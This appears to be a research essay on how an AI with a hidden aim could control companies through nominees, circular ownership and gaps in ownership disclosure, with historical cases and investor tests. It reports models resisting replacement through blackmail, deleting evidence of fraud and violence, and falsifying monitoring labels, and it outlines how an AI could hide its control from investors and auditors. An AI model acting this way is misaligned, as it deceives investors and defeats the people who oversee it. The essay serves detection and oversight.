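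In (a) the company tells the truth, but its disclosure doesn't reveal the hidden aim. In (b) a nominee's name can appear on the form whether or not the nominees are honest. If they falsely claim to own the shares, the company names them as owners at the first step. If they admit that they follow an AI's instructions, the search moves on to the third step, where the company may well name the same people as managers. A careful reader could still tell from the honest form that the company had failed to find an owner, because it would list only managers.

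In case (c), if a human investor bought 30% of a company that had no other human owner, that investor would be its genuine beneficial owner under the first step. The investor might not know that nobody else was behind the company.

Countries differ in how they collect this information. FATF revised its standard in 2022 to require that a public body hold ownership information unless the country has an equally efficient alternative. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) recommends combining several sources, such as the company's own records and a registry, because countries that did so were better at preventing the misuse of companies. With several sources, a lie to the registry may not match what the company told its bank, though nominees who give everyone the same answer would avoid such a mismatch.

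### Companies without human members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern worked out how somebody could create case (c) on purpose. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes his method, which uses two limited liability companies. A person forms both and gives them identical internal rules under which an autonomous system makes all the decisions. The person then makes each company a member, or part-owner, of the other, and finally withdraws from both.

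Each company still has one member, the other company, so a law that requires companies to have members has no obvious effect. The AI is still property in law, but it controls two legal persons that can own assets, sign contracts and go to court. The circular ownership avoids a dispute over whether a company can continue without members. Bayern believed it could, but the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that New York's statute and a widely used model statute would allow this only for short periods.

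LoPucki argues that most other kinds of American company would work too, including corporations, which normally have a board of human directors. To test this, LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation whose founding document said it would have no board and another company would manage it. Delaware accepted the document and, later, an annual report that named no director. However, accepting a filing does not mean that officials have ruled it valid. Arbel and colleagues cite the section of Delaware's code that requires directors to be human, but LoPucki reads that section as not applying to a corporation without directors.

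Foreign law was somewhat stricter. None of the eight jurisdictions LoPucki examined allowed a company without members, and five required the owners to appoint a human representative. But all eight let one company own another, and only China barred owners from replacing the representative at will.

Finding compliant humans is also easy, because supplying nominee directors is an established business. LoPucki mentions two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships in the records of four tax havens. One sample contract requires the nominee to resign within seven days of a request, and the majority shareholder of a Delaware corporation can dismiss a director immediately in writing. An AI could therefore quickly replace a nominee who disobeyed, but each replacement would add one more person who knew about the arrangement and might reveal it.

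Governments would have had difficulty noticing any of this in 2018. LoPucki describes experiments in which J.C. Sharman and other researchers asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to form anonymous companies. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, then opened an account for it at one of America's five largest banks. The bank asked only for an unnotarised scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

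LoPucki thought a duty to disclose beneficial owners would force an AI-controlled company either to admit the truth or to falsely name a human. Falsely naming a human is risky, since investigators report that "front men" usually confess when police confront them.

Bayern was less worried than LoPucki about the consequences, arguing that a company without humans gives an AI few abilities that it couldn't get from one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answered that a collaborator has moral limits, fears prison and can't be copied, and predicted that AI-controlled companies would do best in crime.

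Bayern seems closer to correct for a business that wants respectable investors. An investor's lawyer checks who owns the shares and would quickly find two companies that owned each other. A patient AI would do better in case (a), where its human owners are pleased with its work and can sign the documents truthfully.

### What has changed since 2018

LoPucki expected the United States to keep letting companies hide their owners, which was wrong for a while. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026) describes what followed. From January 2024, about 32 million companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. After courts had blocked the requirement several times, the Treasury stopped enforcing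 it against American companies in March 2025. An interim rule that month limited the requirement to about 20,000 foreign companies, less than 0.1% of the original number.

In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) also announces that FinCEN will delete what Americans have already reported. Foreign companies still have to name their foreign owners but not their American ones. A nominee with an American passport would therefore stay out of the database whether the company is American or foreign.

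Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* says the exemption is not necessarily the end of the Act for American companies. The Act remains in force, and because the exemption is only a Treasury rule, a later administration could try to narrow it.

The retreat matters less to investors than to the police, because the federal database was never open to the public. Banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account, although Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN now has to revise that rule too. An AI-run business can't easily do without a bank account, so it would probably have to answer the bank's question.

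Britain, by contrast, has kept a public register of the people who control companies since 2016. In November 2025 it began requiring those people and company directors to verify their identity, with a year's transition for existing companies. Identity checks make it harder for an AI to register a company under an invented name, but they do little to expose a real person acting as a nominee, because they don't show whose instructions that person follows.

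In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access to ownership registers, which made ownership information harder for outsiders to see. That information may soon become more informative, though. A regulation due to apply from July 2027 will require a company that can't identify a beneficial owner to declare this, explain why, and list its senior managers separately. A company in case (c) would then have to state in writing that it had no human owner, or make a false declaration.

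Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws prevent an AI from owning shares in its own name, but Bayern's method doesn't require this, because the companies are the legal persons and the AI only makes their decisions. The laws may even keep an AI off official forms, since most disclosure duties apply only to persons.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers. A company could probably still comply by giving the title to a human who approved whatever the AI proposed.

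### Registering whoever benefits

The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, has considered how ownership rules should deal with AI. It distinguishes four situations:

- A human controls a company but uses AI to invent the identity of its registered owner.
- A human controls many companies and uses AI to register them automatically.
- A human registers a company and then leaves an AI in sole control.
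- An AI both registers and controls a company.

The first two are familiar problems that now involve new tools. The Tax Justice Network compares them to using nominees and selling ready-made companies. Ordinary circular ownership isn't new either. If John sets up two companies that own each other, he usually still signs their contracts and runs their bank accounts, so an investigator can identify him as the person in control.

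The other two situations are harder because there may be no human who controls the company. A founder who pays for an AI service and doesn't understand it may have no real influence over the company's decisions. Somebody who asks an AI to make money may not even own the companies it sets up. The Tax Justice Network therefore wants the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already takes account of rights to benefits such as dividends. Under the wider definition, registries might have to collect bank account and payment details as well as passports, and at least one human could be liable for any harm the company did.

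This would work well against a person who uses an AI as cover and collects the profits. But it assumes that such a person exists, and an AI pursuing its own aim may keep reinvesting the profits and pay no dividends. If the company does pay dividends, the beneficiaries are the investors it is deceiving. A registry could list all of them correctly without helping to identify the controller, and holding them liable would punish people who may have known nothing.

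### What securities law adds

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to name its directors and executive officers and describe their careers. The definition of an executive officer includes people who make policy without holding a formal title. An AI that made all the policy wouldn't count, because an AI isn't a person. Young companies usually raise money privately and avoid most of these duties, but many still file a short notice that names their directors and executives.

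Anyone who controls more than 5% of a listed company's shares must also disclose their identity and voting power. LoPucki argues that an AI could again keep itself off the form, but that a controlling shareholder with no human behind it would look suspicious and probably attract an investigation. Nominees could claim that they alone decided how to vote. They would be misleading the market unless that were true, in which case they could shut the AI out whenever they liked. LoPucki concludes that an AI could conceal its control of a public company only through securities fraud.

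Much the same is true of private companies, because the main American fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also covers private sales of shares. It forbids false statements about material facts, as well as half-truths, which mislead by omitting something material. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that pure silence does not break this rule, but a company that shows investors a slide about its management team has said something about who runs it.

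Who runs a company is almost certainly material. In 1964 the SEC ruled on Franchard, a property company that had sold shares largely on the reputation of Louis Glickman, who controlled it. Glickman had secretly moved company money into his own business and pledged his shares as security for loans. The SEC held that investors needed this information to judge management's quality and integrity. The weight venture capitalists give to a company's team supports the same conclusion.

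Concealing that an AI is in charge would therefore probably be fraud. This weakens the argument about investors in case (b), because a fraud check would have something to find. The company's revenue may be real, but its account of who makes the decisions is false, and background checks and reference calls might reveal that. There is less evidence than in an accounting fraud, because no bank or share registry keeps an independent record of who thought of a decision.

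None of this covers case (a), in which a company truthfully tells investors that an AI runs it. The company has disclosed its controller, and Franchard provides little basis for requiring it to disclose the controller's aims. Glickman's transfers and loans had already happened, so the company could have described them, but a patient AI has done nothing comparable. The SEC also did not require prospectuses to say whether directors had properly performed their duties, so Franchard doesn't require a general report on the character of everyone in charge.

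### An aim that no human knows of

Suppose the retailer's founders believe that their AI's only goal is to sell goods at a profit, and they tell investors so. If they are wrong, their statement is false but probably not fraudulent, because Rule 10b-5 requires an intent to deceive or something close to it, such as recklessness.

The rules are stricter when a company sells newly registered shares to the public. Investors can then recover money from the company for a materially false statement in its registration documents, even if nobody meant to deceive them. An unqualified statement that the AI had no other goals could make the retailer liable. Its lawyers would probably add "we believe" to the sentence, and a sincerely held belief is much harder to challenge in court. Investors also couldn't prove the hidden aim until something had revealed it, and by then the AI might have spent the money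 needed to compensate them.

The AI may know its own aim. A company normally knows what its officers know, but an AI is not legally an officer, and it is unclear whether a court would treat its knowledge as the company's. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) raises a similar difficulty about a start-up whose AI agent writes glowing financial forecasts for investors. Whether the agent has committed fraudulent misrepresentation depends partly on the facts, but the agent has no legal personhood, and it may be hard to hold the human founder liable for what an autonomous system did. If courts decided that a company knows what its AI knows, a hidden aim could amount to fraud by the company even if no human was guilty. The company would pay the damages, and the remaining shareholders would bear much of the cost.

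A company might instead have to disclose the general risk that an AI manager has a hidden aim. American courts weigh both how likely an uncertain event is and how much it would matter. If the retailer is worth $300 million and there is a 2% chance that its AI will eventually destroy that value, the expected loss is $6 million, which a reasonable investor might want to know. But every company with an AI manager could print the same warning, including those whose AI had no such aim. The warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not help investors decide which companies to avoid.

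If an alignment audit found signs of a hidden aim, the founders could not keep quiet about it while assuring investors that the AI was reliable, because that would be an ordinary half-truth. This gives founders a reason not to commission an audit, since they are unlikely to be liable for fraud over something they don't know. A contract that requires reasonable enquiries, as the revised British model documents do for some promises, weakens that incentive, but only if an alignment audit counts as a reasonable enquiry.

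### Two proposals for AIs without clear owners

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that would act only through a secure digital certificate. Its human owners would give the certificate to a senior AI manager, which could then grant narrower permissions to other AIs. A contract made without the certificate would not bind the company, and every valid action would be traceable to the human owners.

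Arbel and colleagues also want AIs themselves to respond to the law. An A-corp would own the money and compute that its managers need for their goals, so the managers would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and fines and damages would deter it because it would have resources to lose.

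This would help with case (b), if the law made A-corps compulsory, and it would outlaw case (c). It would also leave a useful record of which company had authorised what. But an owner can be a nominee, and LoPucki's work suggests that an AI could avoid the scheme by moving to a country that hadn't adopted it. A more basic difficulty is that the process Arbel and colleagues describe favours companies that protect their resources and pursue their goals consistently, and nobody outside the company has to know what those goals are. A patient AI with a hidden aim would do well. Fines would give it a good reason to obey while it was building up resources, but they would stop working once it could put those resources beyond a court's reach.

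Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, treats the AI as property and proposes rules for who owns it. If the AI can be traced to an owner, or runs on a server that only one person or firm uses, Fagan would apply accession, the doctrine that gives a thing to the owner of what it is attached to. If it runs in the cloud and nobody can trace its owner, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would own it. If capturing an AI costs more than it is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

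Fagan's main concern is tax. An automated tax-filing service with no traceable owner might pay no tax on its income, undercut its competitors and drive them out. People might even deliberately give up ownership of an AI while continuing to use its services. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that when an AI creates another AI without instructions, nobody owns the new one. He also thinks leaving its work untaxed would be a bad idea. Fagan replies that ordinary property law can supply an owner.

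These rules fit a stray program better than a company with investors. In case (a), the AI already has a traceable owner or a licence from its developer. In Bayern's arrangement, the two companies could own the software, so a court might have to look past their circular ownership before it could call the AI ownerless. An AI could also arrange for a friendly nominee to "capture" it first, which would give it a lawful owner of its choosing. Even an honest captor would have little incentive to investigate the AI's aims, because the captor would be gaining a business that already made money.

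## Earlier businesses that made real money for a hidden purpose

Nobody has caught an AI running a company for a hidden aim, but people have run companies that way. In the most relevant cases, the revenue was real, unlike Madoff's trades, and only the purpose or the controller was secret. Outside investors played little part in these cases, which mostly show how customers, employees, police and intelligence services dealt with the problem that investors would face.

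### A cipher company owned by spies

Crypto AG, based near Zug in Switzerland, sold machines that governments used to encrypt their messages. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in equal shares from its founder, Boris Hagelin. The agencies then had its machines weakened so they could read the customers' messages. Friendly governments could buy secure versions, but most others got the weak ones.

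*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which draws on leaked internal histories by the CIA and the BND, puts the price the agencies paid for the company at about $5.75 million. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* puts it at about $7 million. Either way, the agencies bought a good business. Sales grew from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, or about 28% a year, and by around 1980 the company had some $20 million in cash. The agencies split the profits each year and spent them on other operations. The BND delivered the CIA's share in cash in an underground car park.

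Crypto's ownership structure would have defeated most of the checks that banks and investors' lawyers make. Its bearer shares belonged to whoever held them, so no register listed the owners. According to Crypto Museum, the Liechtenstein law firm that fronted for the owners knew only of a German trust company. The trust company thought it was acting for a German federal property agency. The BND passed half the shares to the CIA in a private memorandum. Siemens, which advised Crypto on technology, had agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

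Even so, this hidden purpose was easier to find than a patient AI's would be, because it was present in every weakened machine. The company's own engineers kept finding it. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repaired Syria's machines, and the NSA, America's code-breaking agency, complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in 1977. Wagner then hired Mengia Caflisch, an engineer whom NSA officials thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, worked out that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message.

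Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that Crypto was not entirely free to act. They took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits, and the explanation seemed to quieten them. The agencies also recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to design weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like human error if anyone found them. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. Widman said that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto.

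### Two police inquiries

Frutiger, Crypto's former head of research, told the Swiss federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered the weaknesses in its machines. Both claims were true. He said in 2020 that he had known about the operation all along and had left for reasons of conscience. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, the police asked the army's signals office for help. The office took until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country, and a year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

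A second chance to expose Crypto came in 1992, when Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the weaknesses. Iran released him after nine months for $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. Bühler took his suspicions to the press, and in 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other current and former staff, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any tampering. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by German capital, and closed the inquiry in 1995 without identifying the owners.

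Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto, but it assured the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence services behind the company. The parliamentary committee found that the service put its own intelligence gathering and its relations with the Americans first, since it wanted to read messages from the weak machines too. Finding the hidden purpose had given it a reason to protect the arrangement. An investor making a lot of money from an AI-run business might also have a reason to protect it after finding a hidden purpose.

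At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended contracts after the Bühler affair, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. Egypt had switched suppliers years earlier, after long complaining about security. According to Crypto Museum, it chose an Austrian company that the BND also controlled. Owners who replaced a suspect AI with another model from the same developer could make a similar mistake.

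By the mid-1990s Crypto no longer made a profit and survived on American government money. The CIA, which had bought out the Germans in 1993, kept it going until 2018 and then sold its assets. Proof of who had owned it came out in February 2020, after the operation had ended and almost 50 years after the original purchase. In the last two decades, an outside shareholder could reasonably have asked why anyone was still paying for a shrinking company. In the profitable years, the best clue was that managers kept stopping engineers from improving the product.

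### Aum Shinrikyo's shops and software firms

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 12 people by the count at the time. It had sold cheap computers through its own shops since the 1980s. *From Sarin to Software* (Wehrfritz, 2000) says the shops grew into a $1 billion empire, but it is unclear what that figure measures.

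In this first period, Aum's ownership of the shops was less of a secret than what Aum was doing. NCJRS, an American library of crime research, has an estimate of $30 million for the chemical weapons programme that Aum began around 1993. Wehrfritz's figure is too loose for a precise comparison, but $30 million is about 3% of it, which suggests that a large business can pay for something terrible with a small part of its income. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Aum had nearly completed a sarin plant by the end of 1994. A plant needs buildings, chemicals and trained staff, so an inspector would have had plenty to find, but it was at the group's own compound, where the shops' customers had no reason to go.

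People had complained about Aum for years, but the police had done little, partly because it was a religious organisation. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) traces murders, kidnappings and burglaries back almost to the date of the group's legal recognition. Because Aum broke the law so early, it is a poor match for an AI that stays within the law until it is ready. The complaints and crimes gave the police plenty of reasons to look at Aum, but none of those reasons came from the shops' accounts.

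Aum's businesses came back after the attack. The Japan Times' *Surveillance finds Aum back on line in big way* (1998) reports that six shops sold computers and parts at lower prices than discount stores, and that Japan's security agency estimated their 1997 sales at 4 billion yen or more. The staff were live-in followers who kept about 10,000 yen a month, less than $100, and gave the rest of their pay to the group. The agency estimated sales of 7 billion yen for 1998, according to The Japan Times' *Aum regrouping for Armageddon in September* (1999). The profits are unknown.

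Aum also set up five software firms, and this time it hid its control of them. The firms employed about 40 followers for little or no pay, so they could bid up to a third less than competitors. They mostly worked as subcontractors. A government department might hire a well-known technology company, which passed the job to a smaller one, and so on down to programmers the department had never heard of. Wehrfritz dates the first contracts to 1996, a year after the attack, and says that no client complained. CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*, a collection of press reports, adds that the firms had a reputation for good systems at low prices.

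Their cover lasted about four years. In February 2000 the police searched eight Aum premises because they suspected a follower of lying in a rental contract for a Tokyo flat. One was a software firm, and The Japan Times' *State agencies did business with Aum company* (2000) reports that the police found the Defence Agency and several ministries in its customer records. The first count of clients was more than 90, but by April it had reached 190, and the work included a command and control system for Japan's navy, according to CESNUR.

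The police suspected that Aum had tried to steal data through these contracts. Its spokesman said the work was purely commercial. If he was right, Aum secretly controlled the software firms only to raise money. The clients were still horrified, and they shut down networks and closed databases. Their reaction suggests that they cared a great deal about who owned their suppliers, even though none of them seems to have checked.

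### Companies that organised crime takes over

Research on Italian companies covers far more businesses, though in less detail. *The Economic Effects of Mafia* (Mirenda, Mocetti and Rizzica, 2022) examines how the 'Ndrangheta, a criminal organisation from Calabria in southern Italy, moved into companies in the centre and north. It combines investigators' records of 'Ndrangheta families with data on companies' owners, directors and accounts to track a company's results before and after someone with apparent links to those families joined it.

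Revenue rose after infiltration, but the companies' use of labour and other inputs didn't rise to match. One explanation is money laundering, in which a company records criminal cash as if customers had paid it. Any sales recorded this way were false, and an ordinary fraud check could have found them. The 'Ndrangheta also favoured companies in financial trouble and industries that depend on public contracts. A struggling company needs money and may not ask where it comes from. In that case the investor has the hidden purpose, and the company should have done due diligence on the investor.

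*Mafias and Firms* (Arellano-Bover et al., 2024) looks at motives more directly, using data from Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. It distinguishes three kinds of infiltrated company. A criminal group uses the first kind to support its crimes, and helps the second to compete by criminal means, such as threatening rivals. The group keeps the third kind away from its crimes and values it as an investment or for its respectable connections. This evidence doesn't fit the common view that every infiltrated company is a front for money laundering.

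The third motive is closest to the argument about AI. A company that a criminal group keeps free of crime may have accurate accounts, real customers and an owner with good reason to avoid attention. Researchers can find such companies only by matching their owners and directors with names already on police or bank lists, and no such list exists for AI systems.

### North Korean programmers under false names

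North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities and takes most of their pay. Many do the work competently, but they hide their real employer and where the money goes. The American government says some of it funds weapons programmes. A United Nations panel reported in 2024 that the workers brought in an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year.

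The scheme tests employers' checks, not investors'. An employer wants to know whether an applicant can do the job and is who they claim to be. But investors face a similar difficulty, because they can tell little from good work about who benefits from it.

Christina Chapman helped the workers hide their location by keeping dozens of employers' laptops running in her Arizona home. The workers logged in through them from abroad and so appeared to be in the United States. The Justice Department said the scheme involved more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. It ran for about three years before the FBI searched her home in October 2023, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

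The warning signs that American agencies give employers mostly concern identity. Applicants avoid appearing on camera, ask for the laptop to be sent to an address that isn't on their documents, or log in from several places within a short time. These signs can be missing. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. It found out when the new laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. The worker would have lasted longer by just doing the job, as a patient AI presumably would.

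### How the secrets came out

| Business | How long the secret lasted | Who had a chance to notice | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Almost 50 years | Engineers, customers, Swiss police and intelligence | Journalists with leaked agency histories |
| Aum's shops, as funding for weapons | Until 1995 | Police, after many complaints | The subway attack and the searches after it |
| Aum's software firms | About four years | Up to 190 clients and their main contractors | A police search over a rental contract |
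| Infiltrated Italian companies | Varies | Banks, rivals, public buyers | Mostly criminal investigations |
| North Korean IT workers | About three years in the Arizona case | Employers | Location and device records, an FBI search |

Insiders at Crypto noticed first, but Frutiger and Bühler had only suspicions and technical details, and neither could produce a document that named the owners. Journalists kept the suspicions alive. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported on notes of a meeting at which NSA officials, posing as consultants, had given their real names. Proof came only when somebody leaked the histories that the owners had written about themselves.

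The police succeeded against Aum by investigating other offences. According to the Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter, their legal ground for the searches in March 1995 was the kidnapping of a Tokyo notary, because an Aum official's fingerprints were in the rented van. Five years later, their legal ground was the contract for a flat. Organisations that break one law often break others, and a small offence can give investigators access to everything. The AI agents that fixed prices in Andon's simulations would give investigators this kind of opening, but an AI that obeyed every law while it waited would not.

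Banks have a mixed record of detecting such businesses. Their reports help Italian investigators find infiltrated companies. According to CESNUR, one Japanese bank refused to open an account in Aum's new name because the paperwork was inadequate, but by then the whole country knew about the group. The agencies that owned Crypto avoided bank scrutiny by moving profits in cash.

No account of Crypto AG or Aum describes an investor or lender discovering anything. This is weak evidence that investors would miss a hidden purpose, because neither organisation had much need for investors or lenders. The CIA and the BND bought Crypto outright and later subsidised it, and Aum had its followers' labour. A venture capitalist who spent three weeks examining one of Aum's software firms might have called former employers, visited the office and wondered why 40 skilled programmers worked for almost nothing,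 but as far as the records show, none did.

### Why these cases are an imperfect guide

Only the businesses that were exposed can be studied. If others kept their secret for good, the known cases overstate the chance of exposure and understate how long a typical secret lasts. Nobody can estimate how many cases are missing. Crypto would have been one of them if nobody had leaked the histories, and it would now look like an ordinary company that failed to keep up with the internet.

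The purposes were also already active, so they left physical or financial traces that an AI waiting to act would not yet have made.

The greatest difference is that all of these schemes needed people. Suppose everyone who knows a secret has a 1% chance each year of revealing it, independently of the others. One person would have about a 62% chance (0.99^48) of keeping it for 48 years, the time between Crypto's purchase and its sale. Twenty people would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.99^960) of all keeping it that long. Crypto's secret lasted much longer than these odds would suggest, partly because its keepers were loyal, and partly because a person can reveal a secret without being able to prove it.

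An AI that works through human nominees has the same weakness the CIA had, and its nominees would probably be less loyal than intelligence officers. In an openly AI-run company, no human needs to know the aim, so there may be nobody who could reveal it.

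## Warning signs and tests that could still expose a hidden aim

A patient AI has nothing false in its accounts, but it may still have to prepare to pursue its hidden aim. It could need resources that the business doesn't, and owners who won't interfere later. Investors could look at what the company buys and what it refuses to agree to, or test the AI directly. But honest companies show most of the same warning signs, and the tests have worked best on AIs that were poor at hiding their aims.

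### Spending that the business doesn't explain

Computing power that the business doesn't need is probably the best warning sign in the accounts, because most long-term aims would require some extra computing. Suppose the online retailer from the earlier example handles 100,000 orders a month and pays $50,000 for compute, or 50 cents an order. Two years later it handles 200,000 orders a month and pays $300,000, or $1.50 an order. At the old rate the bill would be $100,000, so investors might ask what the other $200,000 is for.

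There may be good answers. The AI might now screen every order for stolen cards, or the company might have bought capacity in advance at a discount. The AI might also be inefficient, like the agent whose tokens cost as much as its café's sales. Investors with enough influence could have somebody switch off the extra work for a month and see whether sales, fraud losses or complaints change. If nothing changes, the work was wasteful, was research that will be useful later, or served some other purpose. The experiment wouldn't show which, but the AI would then have to justify a specific piece of work instead of a total.

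Subsidiaries are harder to judge, because companies create them for many ordinary reasons. A subsidiary may hold a foreign licence, reduce a tax bill or protect the rest of the group from lawsuits. It deserves more attention if it owns valuable equipment but has no customers, or if it operates in an unrelated industry.

Even then, other people may explain the purchase away. A commenter on an online forum imagined an AI-controlled company like Google buying up makers of battle robots or investing heavily in human bioengineering without saying why. Judging by press coverage of Google's real investments, the commenter expected many people to work hard to invent plausible cover stories for the AI. This seems right for a large company with a record of success, since outsiders assume that it has a strategy. A small retailer that bought a robot maker would face more questions. Investors would do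 better to ask for a written business case before the purchase, with a forecast of what it will earn, because a cover story invented afterwards makes no prediction that could fail.

Payments to connected companies also have ordinary explanations. Related firms often share a warehouse or buy supplies together to get a better price. The usual check, asking an unrelated supplier for a quote, would expose a payment of twice the market price. But a 10% overpayment on $5 million of annual purchases would divert $500,000, and honest quotes can differ by that much. Ownership records may also miss the connection if the only link between the supplier and the company is that copies of the same model run both. Two companies will often use the same model by coincidence, because a handful of developers supply most businesses.

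### Refusals, scripted officers and resistance to replacement

Keeping all profits is weak evidence that an AI-run company has a hidden aim. It leaves the AI more money to use, but most fast-growing companies pay no dividends either. If 95% of companies with a hidden aim kept all their profits, and 80% of honest growth companies did too, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2.

Refusing to give investors vetoes is weak evidence of a hidden aim, since many human founders accept a lower valuation to keep control. Investors might learn more by proposing a narrow veto that an honest company would have little reason to reject, such as one over a retailer's loans to unrelated businesses. But a patient AI could realize that refusing would look suspicious, agree to the veto, and then break the agreement when it was ready to act.

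Unscripted questions could expose nominees after the investment as well as in the first meetings. The investor could call a director without warning and ask them to choose between two suppliers, or to describe the last time the board rejected a proposal. A poor answer may be innocent, because the director may be nervous or may have delegated the subject. A finance chief, for example, may know nothing about suppliers. The test is pointless in an openly AI-run company, where nobody claims that the humans make these decisions.

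An AI may have sensible reasons to object to being replaced, even though such resistance sounds like the most alarming sign of a hidden aim. The new model may be worse, customers may notice, and moving years of records to another system is expensive. Human managers make the same arguments about themselves, sometimes correctly. However, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes experiments from 2025 in which models in simulated companies sometimes turned to blackmail when they learned that somebody planned to replace them. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

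Temporarily replacing the AI would reveal more than arguing about replacing it permanently. The owners could have another developer's model run the retailer for two weeks. A patient AI would probably cooperate, because losing two weeks is better than being exposed. But the test would show whether people can still take the AI off the bank accounts, and the substitute might flag payments for something the company doesn't seem to use. Similarly, new engineers at Crypto AG, the company secretly owned by spy agencies, noticed the weak machines because they hadn't yet learned to leave them alone.

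Several signs together should raise suspicion more than one does, but less than they would if they were independent. Suppose each of three signs is twice as common among companies with a hidden aim as among those without one. If the signs were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In the earlier example, a venture that passed investors' ordinary checks but showed all three signs would then have about a 15% chance of having a hidden aim, up from 2.2%. But rapid growth alone can lead a company to buy spare compute, form subsidiaries and keep its profits. If growth explains all three signs, the combined ratio is closer to 2 and the chance is about 4%.

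### Who produces the evidence

In an AI-run business, the AI would write most of the innocent explanations for warning signs. It would draft the business case for a subsidiary, compare the suppliers' quotes and prepare the report on how the company uses its compute. So it matters whether AI systems will tamper with records to protect a company.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested this with 16 models. Each played an agent that watched staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and was told to keep the firm profitable, obey the chief executive and delete messages that could create legal liability. In the scenario, an employee writes that he has found proof of fraud and will confront the chief executive before telling federal investigators. He later writes that he is stuck in the basement and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the agent that he has dealt with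 the employee "permanently" and asks it to delete everything the employee sent that day.

Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. Twelve of the 16 suppressed the evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven did so every time. Many first wrote that they were covering up fraud and violence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

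The result is more about obedience than initiative, because the prompt told the agents to delete such messages. None of the agents had an aim of its own. Rivasseau ran the tests in January 2026, when several of the models were already old. The good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because some models may have known they were in a test. When Rivasseau asked the four that refused, Claude Sonnet 4 always said it was in one, but the question itself may have revealed the test.

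The problem persists in newer models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe frontier models from several developers assisting fraud and sabotaging code. Some also falsified labels meant for monitoring other AIs. An investor who hired one AI to check another's records would have to consider the risk of similar falsification.

Checking records with outside parties matters more for an AI-run company than for one run by people. A human manager who wants to rewrite the records usually needs help from the bookkeeper and the IT staff, and any of them might report it. An AI with access to every system could take a few minutes to change the invoices, the emails about them and the record of the meeting that approved them, but it can't change the copies that the bank and the cloud provider hold. The model's developer may also keep logs of what the AI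 wrote, although privacy terms may prevent an investor from seeing them.

The outside record has to be as detailed as the claim it is supposed to confirm. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, show why with a medical example. A doctor knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. A new test divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the doctor asks an AI how the test result relates to need. In truth, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs it and two thirds of the larger group do. Since

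0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4

the report agrees with everything the doctor knows. The doctor then treats the whole of the larger group, and every one of those treatments is a mistake.

The retailer's compute bill has the same weakness. The cloud provider can confirm the $300,000 total, but the AI can divide it among order screening, forecasting and customer service in any way that adds up. To catch a false division, the investor needs the provider's own record of which programs ran and for how long.

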